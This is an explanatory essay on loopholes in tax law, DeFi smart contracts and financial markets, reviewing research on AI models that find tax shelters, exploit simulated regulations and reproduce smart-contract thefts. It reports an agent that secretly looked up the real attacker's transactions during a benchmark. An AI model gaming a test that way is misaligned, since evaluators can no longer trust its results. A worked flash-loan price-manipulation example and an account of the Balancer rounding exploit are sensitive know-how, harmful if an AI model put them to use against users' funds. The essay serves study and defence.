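Courts and tax authorities can consider what a law was intended to do, even after the taxpayer has received the money, whereas a program that scores simulated creatures applies its code regardless of what its designers intended. In one case covered by the 2002 rule, a company could have claimed a $50,000 tax loss without losing anything, and the IRS rejected this as inconsistent with the intent of the law. In 2003 the US Treasury issued a rule against the Son-of-BOSS tax shelter that applied back to October 1999, although courts disagreed about whether it could be retroactive. By 2005 the IRS had collected more than $3 billion from people who had used the shelter.

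Whether this deters anyone depends on the odds. Suppose a shelter saves an amount of tax $T$ and the adviser charges a fee $F$. The authorities successfully challenge it with probability $q$, in which case the taxpayer repays the tax with a penalty of a fraction $p$ of it. The expected gain is

$$T\,\bigl[1 - q(1+p)\bigr] - F$$

With a fee of 10% of the tax saved and a 20% penalty, the shelter is worth trying as long as $q$ is below 75% (ignoring interest and legal costs). Taxpayers can sometimes avoid the penalty by disclosing the scheme and showing that it had a reasonable legal basis, which raises the threshold to 90%. A wealthy taxpayer who doesn't expect an audit may therefore use a scheme that would probably fail in court.

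Enforcement is also slow. According to Judge Beghe's opinion in *Tigers Eye Trading, LLC v. Comm'r*, one Son-of-BOSS case was still before the US Tax Court after a December 2009 decision, more than nine years after the IRS listed the shelter. Prison deters much more strongly than repayment, but governments normally have to prove dishonesty to imprison someone.

### Loopholes with supporters

Some tax loopholes have powerful supporters, whereas software developers rarely want to keep a vulnerability. Private-equity managers receive part of their pay as a share of their fund's profits, known as *carried interest*, and the United States often taxes this at the lower rate for investment gains. Presidents Obama, Trump and Biden all called for an end to this treatment. In 2017 Congress only lengthened the time a fund must hold an investment for the lower rate to apply, and in 2022 Senate Democrats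 dropped a tighter limit to win a colleague's vote.

Congress has had so many opportunities to close the carried interest loophole that it is arguably a policy Congress accepts rather than a flaw. The OECD minimum tax has faced similar pressure. In early 2026 the participating countries agreed to exempt US-based multinational groups from its main international top-up taxes.

### AI searches for loopholes

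Schneier argued in 2021 that AI systems would eventually find loopholes in tax codes and other social rules, perhaps faster than governments could close them. He expected this to happen first in financial systems, because an AI would need rules that a computer can process, and much of the law is too ambiguous for that. Ambiguity is now less of an obstacle because language models can work from the ordinary text of a law, but it still makes it hard to tell whether a proposed loophole would work.

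*Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) tested two AI models on 36 known US tax strategies, 29 of them from an IRS list. The models received the relevant law, the taxpayer's circumstances and the goal. A tax expert judged that OpenAI's o1-preview had produced a fully working strategy in 11 cases and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 7. One of o1-preview's strategies, which appears to be new, uses a shared fund to give the taxpayer most of the loss on one half of an investment and little of the gain on the other half.

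Memorisation probably explains little of this, because the public descriptions deliberately omit details and a model that had memorised the strategies should have done better. The models date from 2024, so current ones would probably do better.

Checking is still expensive. Each strategy in the collection took an expert at least nine hours to write up and verify, and many such experts charge more than $1,000 an hour. AI models were poor substitutes. When Blair-Stanek and colleagues changed a step in each strategy to ensure that the strategy would fail, Claude Sonnet 4 still classified 20 of the 36 as legally viable. Tax law has no equivalent of the tool that automatically detected success in Anthropic's searches for memory errors in software.

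Some researchers translate laws into formal logic so that a program can check the consequences. *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles, 2025) presents a prototype for exposing unknown avoidance schemes. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) describes using language models for the translation. A logic program can show whether the translated rules allow a scheme, but not whether a court would accept it.

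AI models have done worse at finding errors in the text of a law. *Legal Zero-Days* (Sadler and Sherburn, 2025) tested six models on existing statutes that lawyers had changed slightly to introduce serious flaws. The best model found 10% of the flaws, with a margin of error that includes zero. Real flaws of this kind can also go unnoticed for a long time. Australia's constitution has barred dual citizens from parliament since 1901, but it became clear only in 2017 that many members were affected. The deputy prime minister lost his seat, and the crisis took about 18 months to resolve.

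### Rediscovering loopholes in simulated regulations

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested whether a language model would find loopholes without being asked. They took 32 real sets of rules, in areas such as finance, healthcare and immigration, and removed fixes that regulators or companies had later added. They then trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to write plans that scored well under the old rules. They also created 20 sets of rules with planted loopholes and retold each in an invented world, such as a magical academy.

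For each set, the model wrote 60 plans over ten rounds. Google's Gemini 3 Flash worked out the actions in each plan, their results and how many points the plan earned. When a plan exploited a loophole, the researchers' system added a rule against it before the next round. At the end, Gemini judged how many of the known fixes matched a loophole that the model had used. Human reviewers checked 100 of these judgements and agreed with 93.

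| Method, with 60 plans per set | Real rules | Planted loopholes | Planted, invented worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, independent plans | 53.75% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Untrained model, shown each new rule | 42.81% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
| Evolutionary search | 53.44% | 52.39% | 59.49% |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 51.95% | 52.10% |

Qwen3 matched 53.75% of the historical fixes before this training and 61.25% after it, so most of the result comes from what the model could already do. In the invented worlds, it did worse after the training than before.

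Qwen3 may simply have reproduced many of the historical loopholes from the public text it was trained on, since news reports and forums had discussed them. One of its plans matched nine of the ten fixes to airline ticket rules. That plan included the familiar travel tips of booking in a browser's incognito mode and buying "hidden city" tickets, where a traveller buys a cheaper ticket to somewhere further away and gets off at the connection.

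Liu and colleagues didn't directly test whether the model remembered the historical cases. The invented worlds are a partial check, because the model couldn't recognise a real institution there and still found more than half of the loopholes. But the researchers had made sure these loopholes were discoverable, so they may have been easier to find.

The model doesn't seem to have learned Gemini's preferences, which makes it less likely that it was exploiting Gemini's scoring instead of the regulations. When Liu and colleagues showed it pairs of its own plans, it picked the one that had scored better only 53.7% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

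Adding rules didn't stop the model from finding loopholes. In a longer run on the airline rules, it found 65 different ones while the system added 54 rules. Many of the new rules blocked the wording of a plan but left the underlying method available. Making penalties 20 times larger delayed the first success but barely changed how many fixes the model matched. These results support general anti-abuse rules. However, the simulation had no court that could reject a plan because of its purpose, so some of the successful plans might fail in the real world.

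Courts have exploitable procedures too. In Badhe's *LegalSim* (2025), simulated litigants learned to use permitted requests and motions to run up their opponents' costs and put them under time pressure.

Tax authorities can use the same methods as tax advisers. In *OpenAI Cribbed Our Tax Example, But Can GPT-4 Really Do Tax?* (2023), Blair-Stanek and colleagues say they want to build a system called Shelter Check that would find tax shelters before advisers do. They have shared all 36 strategies with IRS researchers and published only five.

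### Why nobody has counted the loopholes

Schneier writes that "we have no idea" whether an AI would find dozens, hundreds or thousands of new loopholes in the tax code. The size of the tax code is also uncertain. He puts the US tax statutes at about 2,600 pages, or 70,000 with regulations and rulings, while Blair-Stanek and colleagues refer to hundreds of thousands of pages, including court decisions. The estimated number of loopholes per page could therefore differ a hundredfold depending on which pages someone counts.

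Loopholes are even harder to count. Advisers keep their best schemes secret, and a court may take ten years to decide whether one works. Curl's developers can judge a reported vulnerability within days, but no single group can say what tax law was meant to do. Many loopholes also depend on how several laws interact, sometimes in different countries, so it isn't clear which law to count them under.

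Estimates of lost revenue can't replace a count of loopholes. The *tax gap* is the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay on time. The IRS projected a gap of $696 billion for 2022 and expected to recover about $90 billion of it. Blair-Stanek and colleagues, citing the IRS, say that tax-minimisation schemes cost the US government more than $600 billion a year. But most of the tax gap comes from income that people don't report correctly, and a legal shelter adds nothing to it because the taxpayer doesn't owe the tax.

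Estimates of avoidance by multinationals come closer to measuring how common loopholes are. The OECD has put the annual revenue loss from moving profits between countries at $100 billion to $240 billion. This shows roughly how much money is at stake, and a fall after a reform could suggest that the reform had worked. But it doesn't show how many loopholes there are, because the same loss could come from one that every large company uses or from a thousand with a few users each.

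## Smart-contract exploits in decentralized finance

*Decentralized finance* (DeFi) consists of exchanges, lenders and other financial services built from *smart contracts*. A smart contract is a program that automatically holds and moves money on a blockchain, a shared record of transactions that many computers keep in sync. If a contract's code lets a stranger withdraw everyone's deposits, the network carries out the withdrawal like any other. The victims usually have no remedy like that of a tax court, which can reject a scheme that follows the wording of the law but defeats its purpose.

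Of the real systems compared here, DeFi is the most like a simulator. Anyone can read a contract's instructions on the chain, and many developers also publish the source code. Contracts on Ethereum and similar chains run one transaction at a time, and the same transactions from the same starting point always give the same result. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) explains that this lets people copy, or "fork", a real deployment into an isolated environment. An attacker can rehearse a theft on the copy as often as necessary, without anyone noticing, and then send the version that works to the real chain. Success is also easy to check, because it shows up as a rise in the attacker's balance.

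An attack that works in rehearsal can still fail on the real chain, because other people's transactions may change the balances first, or a trader's program may detect the profitable transaction in the queue and get a copy in ahead of it. Still, the rehearsal is much closer to the real chain than a simulated robot is to a real one.

### Flash loans

Some thefts work by pushing a price up or down, which takes a lot of money. A thief can get that money through a *flash loan*, which is taken out and repaid within a single transaction. A blockchain transaction takes effect completely or not at all, so if the borrower can't repay at the end, the network cancels every step, including the loan. The lender can therefore lend millions of dollars to an anonymous borrower without collateral, and a failed attempt costs the borrower only the network's fee.

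a16z crypto's *Can AI agents actually pull off DeFi exploits?* explains how attackers use these loans. Many contracts work out the price of an asset from the balances in an exchange's pool, and a large enough trade can briefly distort that price. Suppose a pool holds 1,000 tokens and $1,000, and sets its prices so that the product of the two numbers stays at 1,000,000. The starting price is $1 per token. A separate lending contract takes its price from this pool and lends up to 75% of the value of a deposit. Ignoring fees:

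1. The attacker takes a flash loan of $9,000 and spends it on tokens. The pool now holds $10,000 and 100 tokens, so the price is $100. The attacker has 900 tokens.
2. The attacker deposits 200 tokens with the lending contract, which values them at $20,000 and lends $15,000.
3. The attacker sells the other 700 tokens back to the pool for $8,750.
4. The attacker repays the $9,000, keeps $14,750 and abandons the deposit.

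The lending contract has swapped $15,000 of its users' money for tokens that would sell for $250. Many people could raise the $9,000 for this trade without a flash loan, but the same trade against a pool a thousand times larger takes $9 million.

### Balancer

Balancer is an exchange whose users deposit assets in pools and earn fees when other people trade against them. On 3 November 2025 an attacker took about $128 million from one type of pool in the exchange's second version. Rekt's *Balancer* reports that the theft took just over an hour.

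Smart contracts calculate in whole numbers, so they have to round. In certain trades, one step of Balancer's calculation always rounded down, even when this favoured the trader. The developers knew about the error and described it in a code comment as "expected to be minimal". It was minimal at ordinary balances, but rounding away part of a unit can change a balance of 10 units by almost 10%.

ForkLog's *Balancer Team Identifies Cause of $128 Million Hack* reports Balancer's explanation that users could group several trades and settle them at the end, and that a pool's balance could fall below its normal minimum in the meantime. The attacker used this to make the rounding error significant, then repeated the trades until the small discrepancies added up, much as errors had built up in Sims's swimming simulator.

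Estimates of the loss depend on what they include. Minfin's *На 969% більше* (2025) reports that PeckShield, a security company that tracks thefts, counted $137.4 million in losses for Balancer and the projects that had copied its code, of which $39 million was recovered. AMBCrypto reports that $33 million of the $128 million was recovered within days. Both recoveries are a little over a quarter of the loss.

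### Tests on contracts that thieves had already robbed

Xiao, Killian and colleagues built a test called SCONE-bench, which Anthropic published in December 2025. It contains 405 real contracts that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025 on three blockchains. The test excludes thefts that relied on stolen keys or deceiving someone. An AI agent gets the contract's source code and a copy of the chain from before the theft, and has an hour to write a program that makes a profit of at least 0.1 units of the chain's currency, such as ether.

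Ten AI models, given eight attempts per contract, together exploited 207 of the 405 contracts (51%) and took a simulated $550.1 million. The models may have read about many of the original thefts during training, so Xiao and colleagues also tested contracts that were robbed after the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19 of these 34 contracts (56%), worth up to $4.6 million. Opus 4.5, which had the latest training cutoff, exploited 13 of the 20 contracts robbed after that cutoff (65%).

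The dollar totals depend on very few cases, with two contracts accounting for 92% of the $4.6 million. Xiao and colleagues found almost no relationship between how complex a contract's code was and the amount stolen, which seemed to depend mostly on how much money the contract held. They also report that simulated revenue doubled every 1.3 months over the previous year, but a model can double its revenue by solving a single extra case if that case involves a large sum.

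### A search of contracts with no known flaw

These success rates describe what happens when an agent already has a flawed contract in front of it. To find out how often that happens, Xiao and colleagues ran Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on recent contracts with no known flaws. They started with every contract deployed on one chain, Binance Smart Chain, over six months:

| Filter | Contracts left |
|---|---|
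| Deployed between April and October 2025 | 9,437,874 |
| Follows the standard format for a token | 73,542 |
| Traded at least once in September | 39,000 |
| Has published source code | 23,500 |
| Has at least $1,000 available for trading | 2,849 |

Each model made one attempt per contract. Both found two flaws, apparently the same two, worth $3,694 in total. One contract had a function that was supposed to estimate a user's rewards, but the developers had forgotten to mark it as read-only, so each use credited the user with extra tokens. The other contract collected trading fees for the creators of new tokens. If a creator hadn't named a recipient, anyone could name themselves and collect the fees.

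Two flaws in 2,849 contracts is a yield of 0.07%, or one per 1,425 contracts. Success rates on contracts known to be flawed are 700 to 900 times higher. With only two finds, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between one in 400 and one in 12,000.

Searching with GPT-5 cost $1.22 per contract, or $3,476 in total, and left a profit of only $218. If flaws turn up at the same rate, an attacker has to steal an average of $1,738 per flaw to break even. Xiao and colleagues expect the cost to fall, because attackers could skip unpromising contracts and newer models need less computation. They estimate that an attacker could get 3.4 times as many successful exploits for the same computing budget as six months earlier. If that improvement applied to the whole search, the break-even point would fall to about $510 per flaw.

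The yield is lower than the share of contracts that have a flaw, because the models must have missed some. If $\rho$ is the share of contracts with a profitable flaw and $s$ is the chance that the model exploits such a flaw, then

$$\text{yield} = \rho \times s$$

If the model finds half of all profitable flaws ($s$ = 50%), roughly its rate on past thefts, then about one contract in 700 has such a flaw, and a perfect searcher would find about four in this sample. If $s$ is 5%, the share is one in 70, and a better model could find 20 times as many flaws as this one did. The lower rate is plausible because thieves had already found every flaw in the benchmark, so those flaws may be easier to find than others.

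Both possible rates are well below the nearly four serious flaws per project in Anthropic's survey of open-source software. But most token contracts are far smaller than those projects, and a flaw counted here only if the agent could make money from it.

### Other tests disagree about exploitation

*AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation* (Gervais and Zhou, 2025) describes A1, a system that gives a language model tools for reading contracts and running attacks on a copy of the blockchain, and lets it correct a failed attack up to four times. Using six models, A1 reproduced 17 of 27 past thefts (63%), while ItyFuzz, an established fuzzer, reproduced 10. All 432 runs, which also covered nine other thefts, cost $335 in total.

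OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm built EVMbench from flaws that auditors had found, mostly in public competitions. According to OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026), GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0% at exploiting a selection of these flaws, compared with 33.3% for GPT-5 about six months earlier. Agents did worse at listing the flaws in a whole project, partly because they sometimes stopped after finding one.

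Peng and colleagues suspected that the models had seen many of these flaws during training, since about 36 of the 40 projects dated from before August 2025, so they collected 22 real thefts that took place after every tested model was released. The best agent identified the flaw in 13 of the 20 cases that could be graded (65%). But when five agents each tried to carry out all 22 thefts, with six hours per theft, none of the 110 attempts made a profit. The agents often gave up after failed transactions or couldn't put together the sequence of loans, approvals and trades.

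a16z crypto, the cryptocurrency arm of an investment firm, found a similar gap. It gave GPT-5.4 20 past thefts that had involved manipulating a price, and the agent reproduced 10. It turned out that the agent had been looking up the real thief's transactions. Without access to them, it reproduced 2. With written guidance based on the same 20 thefts, it reproduced 14. In every failure, the agent had correctly identified the flaw but couldn't build a profitable attack, or wrongly decided that there was no profit to make.

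In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Mythos Preview on an updated SCONE-bench with 12 thefts reported since January 2026. Given eight attempts at each, the model succeeded on all 12, for a simulated total of $35 million.

| Test | Thefts attempted | Thefts reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues, Opus 4.5 | 20 | 13 (65%) |
| Gervais and Zhou, six models together | 27 | 17 (63%) |
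| a16z crypto, GPT-5.4 without guidance | 20 | 2 (10%) |
| Peng and colleagues, five agents | 22 | 0 |
| Cheng and colleagues, Mythos Preview | 12 | 12 (100%) |

Better models can't be the whole explanation, because one of the agents that failed on all 22 of Peng and colleagues' thefts used Opus 4.6, the successor to Opus 4.5. The test conditions also differed. SCONE-bench gives the agent a million units of the chain's currency, so the agent doesn't need a flash loan, and a tool that finds the best route for a trade. Peng and colleagues' agents had to obtain the tokens they needed themselves and seem to have had only one attempt at each theft. Anthropic has an interest in the outcome, but so does Peng's co-author Yajin Zhou, who works at BlockSec, a security firm whose human auditors the models might replace.

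These tests all use contracts with a known flaw, so they don't improve the estimate of one in 1,425. Cheng and colleagues didn't report a new search of contracts without known flaws. Such a search would show whether Mythos Preview finds many more flaws or only exploits them better.

### How much thieves steal, and how

Thieves took $2.72 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025 and $8.74 billion in 2026 up to 31 October, according to data from the site DefiLlama cited in *Crypto Hack Losses Triple in 2026* (Frances, 2026). The security company CertiK has higher totals of $3.35 billion and $9.2 billion. The analysis firm Chainalysis counted more than $3.4 billion for 2025 (*Over $3.4 billion in crypto stolen throughout 2025*, The Record).

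Most of this money didn't come from flaws in smart contracts. A single breach on 29 October at Binance, a company that holds its customers' coins, accounts for $6.36 billion of the 2026 total. Bybit, another such company, lost $1.4 billion in February 2025, which was about 40% of that year's total, according to Fortune's *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto* (2025).

Excluding Binance, thefts in the first ten months of 2026 total $2.38 billion, slightly less than the $2.51 billion in the same months of 2025. The number of incidents rose from 120 to 325, so the average theft fell from about $21 million to about $7 million. Protos' *Crypto hackers snatch over $1B in 68 incidents this year* (2026) reports a growing belief that AI tools are behind the extra attacks, especially those on small or old contracts. It adds that AI helps researchers notice thefts they would once have missed.

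CryptoPotato's *Crypto Hacks Drain $1.1B in First Half of 2026* (2026) reports the security firm Blockaid's breakdown of that period's attacks by cause. Nearly four in five of the 212 attacks exploited code, but misuse of privileged keys caused about $790 million of the $1.1 billion in losses. Someone who steals a key, the secret that authorises transactions from an account, can move the money without finding any flaw in the contract. If the two categories don't overlap, roughly 165 attacks on code took at most $310 million, or less than $2 million each on average.

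Protos also quotes an estimate by Pigi Finance that flaws in DeFi protocols cost 3.37% of the assets in them each year. Gervais and Zhou put those assets at more than $111 billion, so that rate would mean losses of about $3.7 billion a year, more than any of the three counts of all cryptocurrency theft in 2025. The estimate probably overstates the current risk because it covers five years, including 2022, when losses were much worse. Doubling Blockaid's $310 million gives an annual rate of at most about 0.6%.

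### Which contracts are left to search

OpenAI warns that widely used contracts get much more scrutiny than those in EVMbench and may be harder to exploit. If a contract has held $100 million for five years, that is good evidence that past searchers couldn't find a way in, because anyone who did could have taken the money. However, Balancer's pools had also survived before someone exploited them, and Blockaid counted about five thefts from old contracts in May and June 2026.

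Badly flawed contracts tend to drop out of the sample because thieves empty them. Gervais and Zhou measured how long the flaws in 19 past thefts had been open before anyone used them. They write that half had been open for more than 24 days, but they probably meant 24 hours. In their simulations, an agent delayed by one day is too late for half of the thefts, which couldn't happen if half of the flaws had stayed open for more than 24 days. If thieves often strike within a day, Xiao and colleagues' search in October 2025 would have missed many contracts that had lost their money since April. The share of contracts with a flaw on the day they go live may therefore be well above one in 1,425.

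Most contracts that thieves ignore hold too little money to be worth robbing. Only 12% of the traded tokens with published code had at least $1,000 available. A yield per contract gives each of these tokens the same weight as an exchange holding hundreds of millions of dollars. Xiao and colleagues' filter also covered only tokens, not the lending contracts and exchanges that hold the largest sums. Those contracts have probably been tested more, but they are also more complicated, so it isn't clear whether their yield would be higher or lower.

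### What defenders can do

Developers normally can't change a smart contract's code after deploying it. Unless they built in a way to replace the code, they can only publish a new contract and ask users to move their money, which may alert thieves to the flaw. Finding flaws before deployment is therefore especially important.

Large projects therefore pay for audits, but an audit covers only the code the auditors saw. Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), of the security company OpenZeppelin, write that their firm had audited versions of Balancer's code that predated the flaw. Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) argues that the usual rule of rounding in the protocol's favour no longer prevents every such flaw. The firm recommends writing down the properties that must always hold, using fuzzers to try to break them, and monitoring the contract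 after release.

AI scans are a cheap addition. The best agent in Peng and colleagues' tests found 47.5% of EVMbench's flaws, including many common mistakes. Finding a flaw also costs a developer much less than it costs a thief. Someone searching for any flawed contract had to pay for about 1,425 runs for each one found, while the developer of either of the two flawed tokens could have checked it for about $1.22 a run.

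Outsiders who search on behalf of defenders don't have this advantage. Gervais and Zhou calculate that if one contract in 1,000 has a flaw, an attacker breaks even when a flaw is worth $6,000, but a defender only when it is worth $60,000. This gap would be expected if a thief takes everything and an honest finder gets a bounty of a tenth of the money at risk. Many small projects offer no bounty, and some have no one to report to. Xiao and colleagues got no reply from the developers of the rewards token, but an anonymous friendly hacker, known as a *white hat*, withdrew the money and returned it to its owners. They found no way to contact the developers of the fee contract, and a thief took about $1,000 from it four days after the AI agents had found the flaw.

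Some contracts have a pause switch that lets their operators stop withdrawals quickly once an attack is under way. In September 2025, monitoring software detected suspicious activity around the lending protocol Venus 18 hours before an attack, according to The Block's *Crypto hacks hit $3.4 billion in 2025, attacks on individual wallets rise*. Venus paused soon afterwards and recovered the money within hours. Balancer also had pause switches, but TodayOnChain reports that the period for using them had expired on the older pools that the attacker drained.

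There are reasons to limit an operator's power to pause or replace a contract, as an expiring switch does. The operator can abuse that power, and a thief who steals the operator's key gains it too. In 2026 thieves took $285 million from the exchange Drift within 12 minutes, and Protos reports that this wasn't an exploit of its smart contracts. A contract that nobody can change is safe from that kind of theft, but any flaws in it can't be fixed.

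Sometimes people can reverse a theft. The operators of Berachain, one of the blockchains where Balancer ran, halted the network and changed its software to take back $12.8 million. Companies that issue digital dollars can freeze stolen ones, and CertiK counts $3.03 billion frozen or returned in October 2026, mostly from the Binance theft. These remedies depend on a group of people agreeing to overrule what the code allowed. This is fairly easy on a small blockchain, but on Ethereum a very large number of independent operators would have to agree.

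## Financial markets, where competition removes exploitable errors

Exploiting an error in a financial market tends to correct it, whereas thieves who exploit a smart contract leave the flawed code on the blockchain. A trader who thinks a share is too cheap buys it, and the buying pushes the price up until the share is no longer cheap. The trader doesn't have to report the error, convince anyone it is real, or wait for a patch.

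In an example from Chicago Booth's *Can the Market Add and Subtract?*, gold costs $100 an ounce in London and $150 in New York, so a trader can buy it in London, sell it in New York and make $50 an ounce before costs. This is *arbitrage*, buying and selling the same thing at the same time for two different prices. Suppose it costs $2 an ounce to trade and ship the gold, and every 1,000 ounces traded raises the London price by $1 and lowers the New York price by $1. After traders have moved 24,000 ounces, gold costs $124 in London and $126 in New York, and they stop because the remaining gap only covers their costs.

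The gap closes this far only if traders compete. Suppose one trader has no rivals and trades every ounce at the final prices. Moving 24,000 ounces would earn nothing, while moving 12,000 would earn $24 an ounce after costs, or $288,000. A lone trader would stop at 12,000 ounces, leaving a gap of $26, more than half of the original error. Rivals would keep trading until the gap only covered costs, because until then each could still profit from moving another ounce.

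### Why some errors have to remain

According to the *efficient-markets hypothesis*, prices already reflect all available information, so nobody can use that information to beat the market. In *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), Grossman and Stiglitz argued that this can't be strictly true if information costs money to gather. If prices reflected all information, nobody would pay to research a company, because they could learn as much from the price for free. But if nobody did research, prices would contain no information, and the first person to do any could profit from it. Markets therefore have to settle somewhere in between, with what they call "an equilibrium degree of disequilibrium".

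In their model, the return on a risky asset is $\theta + \varepsilon$. A trader can pay a cost $c$ to learn $\theta$, but nobody can learn $\varepsilon$. The supply of the asset also varies at random, so a trader who sees a high price can't tell whether others have good news or the asset is just scarce. Traders go on buying information until the informed ones are no better off than the rest, after paying for it. It follows from their equations that the share of the variation in $\theta$ that the price fails to reveal is

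$$1-\rho^2 = \frac{e^{2ac}-1}{n}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the price and $\theta$, $a$ measures how much traders dislike risk, and $n$ is the variance of $\theta$ divided by the variance of $\varepsilon$. The formula holds when some but not all traders buy the information. If $n = 1$ and $ac = 0.05$, the price does not reveal about 10.5% of the variation. Halving the cost of research reduces this to about 5.1%.

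The amount of random variation in supply doesn't appear in the formula because its two effects cancel exactly in this model. More variation hides the informed traders' knowledge better, but this makes research more profitable, so more people do it.

The theory predicts that errors worth much more than the cost of finding and trading on them should be rare and brief, but it doesn't limit the number of smaller ones. The search for flawed token contracts had a similar break-even threshold. Cheaper searching lowers both thresholds, which leads traders to remove smaller errors from the market but gives thieves more contracts worth robbing.

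### What happens after an error becomes public

McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, studied 97 published predictors of which shares would outperform others. One is momentum, the tendency of shares that have recently risen to keep rising. For most predictors, they calculated the return from buying the most promising fifth of shares and *short selling* the least promising fifth, which means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back later for less.

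| Period | Average length | Average monthly return | Estimated fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered by the original study's data | 323 months | 0.582% | |
| From the end of the data to publication | 56 months | 0.402% | 26% |
| After publication | 156 months | 0.264% | 58% |

The simple averages fall by 31% and 55%. The estimated falls differ slightly because they compare each predictor with its own earlier returns.

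Some predictors look good in the original data only by luck, so their returns fall in later data. McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% fall before publication as an upper limit on this effect, because some traders may already have heard about the research. They attribute the other 32 percentage points to investors who learned of the predictor from the publication and traded on it. Trading volume and short selling in the relevant shares also increased after publication. But the returns didn't disappear, and they stayed higher for predictors that rely on volatile or hard-to-trade shares.

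The correction was slow. For the first two years after publication, returns stayed at about their level just before it. In the third and fourth years they were more than 0.4 percentage points a month below the original average, though McLean and Pontiff warn that these finer splits are less reliable. By comparison, the organisations in Qualys's data had fixed two thirds of affected machines three weeks after CISA listed a flaw. A predictor works only on average, so traders may need years of results before they trust it with much money.

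Researchers also disagree about how many of the published predictors were ever real. Kewei Hou, Chen Xue and Lu Zhang reported in 2020 that 65% of 452 predictors failed a standard statistical test after they reduced the influence of very small companies. In 2023 Theis Jensen, Bryan Kelly and Lasse Pedersen found that about 82% of 153 predictors held up, using a method that pools evidence from related predictors and many countries. McLean and Pontiff generally gave small companies as much weight as large ones, so some of the surviving 0.264% a month may come from shares that nobody could trade in large amounts.

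The effect of publication is also uncertain. Predictors that researchers find by mechanically searching company accounts keep about 51% of their returns after the original sample period, compared with 53% for published predictors. Much of the decline might therefore have happened without publication, either because the original returns were partly luck or because traders find the same patterns themselves. *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, on the website of the fund manager CFM, finds that the year of publication alone explains 30% of the variation in how much predictors' risk-adjusted returns decline, with larger declines for newer predictors. That pattern fits either explanation, but the other important variables point to overfitting (mistaking chance patterns in the data for real ones).

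### 3Com and Palm

On 2 March 2000 the network-equipment company 3Com sold about 5% of Palm, its handheld-computer subsidiary, to the public. It planned to give the remaining Palm shares to its own shareholders later that year, about 1.5 for each 3Com share they held. A 3Com share should have cost at least 1.5 times as much as a Palm share, because its owner would get the Palm shares and keep a stake in 3Com's other, profitable business.

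At the end of the first day, a Palm share cost $95.06, so a 3Com share should have cost at least $145, but it cost only $81.81. In *Can the Market Add and Subtract?*, Lamont and Thaler (2003) calculate that these prices implied a value of minus $22 billion for the rest of 3Com. Newspapers pointed this out the next day, but the implied value stayed negative for 47 trading days.

To profit from the error, a trader had to buy 3Com and short Palm, but Palm shares were expensive or impossible to borrow. Lamont and Thaler found clearly negative values in six of 18 similar sales between 1996 and 2000. On paper, buying the parent companies and shorting the subsidiaries earned about 10% a month. They know of individual investors who made money this way, but they don't think traders in general could have earned these returns.

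Cherkes, Jones and Spatt (2024), in *A Solution to the Palm–3Com Spinoff Puzzles*, argue that the prices were reasonable. Owners of publicly traded Palm shares could earn up to 60% of their value a year by lending them to short sellers, while 3Com couldn't lend the shares it still held, so the traded shares were worth more. 3Com's share price implied that each Palm share it held was worth at most $54, 44% below the market price. Nine months of fees at the peak rate would come to 45%, so the fees could explain a gap of about that size.

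But fees were only about 25% a year for part of the spring, and this calculation leaves no value for 3Com's other business. Cherkes and colleagues therefore also rely on investors' doubts about whether 3Com would hand over the shares. These doubts were reasonable, because Mitchell, Pulvino and Stafford, whom Cherkes and colleagues cite, found that prices never converged in 30% of 84 cases of negative implied values. On either account, few traders could make money from the gap even though everyone could see it.

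### When traders run out of money

A trader who can sell short may still run out of money before a mispricing corrects. Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Limits of Arbitrage*, imagine two identical contracts to deliver German government bonds, one priced at 240,000 marks in London and the other at 245,000 in Frankfurt. A trader buys in London, sells in Frankfurt and puts up deposits of 6,500 marks. If both prices move to 242,500, the trader makes 5,000 marks. But if the Frankfurt price first rises to 250,000, the exchange there immediately demands another 5,000 marks. A trader who can't pay has to close the trade at a loss, even though the two prices would eventually have met.

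This problem is worse for professionals who invest other people's money. Clients who see a loss may withdraw because they don't understand the trade well enough to know that it has become more promising. Specialists in the same kind of trade tend to hold similar positions, so they can all lose clients at once. Competition may therefore fail to correct prices when the errors are largest.

### Hard to exploit, but not necessarily working well

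A price can be wrong even though nobody can profit from the error. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls a market *inexploitable* if it offers no such profits, whether or not its prices are right. In one of his examples, optimistic buyers push house prices too high, and someone who expects a crash can refuse to buy but can't short a house. Underpriced houses are rarer, because any investor who notices one can buy it.

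Fees and limits can also stop traders from exploiting a pricing error. During the 2016 US presidential election, one betting market put Hillary Clinton's chance of winning at 60% while another put it at 80%. Someone who backed her on the first and bet against her on the second would have paid 80 cents for a guaranteed dollar. But the first market charged fees on profits and withdrawals, capped each bet at $850 and was open only to Americans, who couldn't legally use the other one.

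Yudkowsky also asks whether a system is *adequate*, meaning that people have already taken the obvious opportunities to make it work better. A system can be inexploitable without being adequate. Curl's security team, for example, is overloaded even though billions of devices depend on its work. Attackers ignore many software flaws because exploiting them isn't profitable, and defenders can have little reason to fix them for the same reason.

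Whether a market can be exploited also depends on who is looking for errors. Prices may contain no errors that today's traders can profit from, but still contain many that a better forecaster could find.

### Which conditions hold elsewhere

Competition removes errors quickly when many people search for them, each gains from correcting them, feedback is fast, and newcomers face few barriers.

| Condition | Large financial markets | Software | Tax law and regulation | Sensors |
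|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many searchers | Yes | For popular programs | Yes, though advisers keep their best schemes secret | Few |
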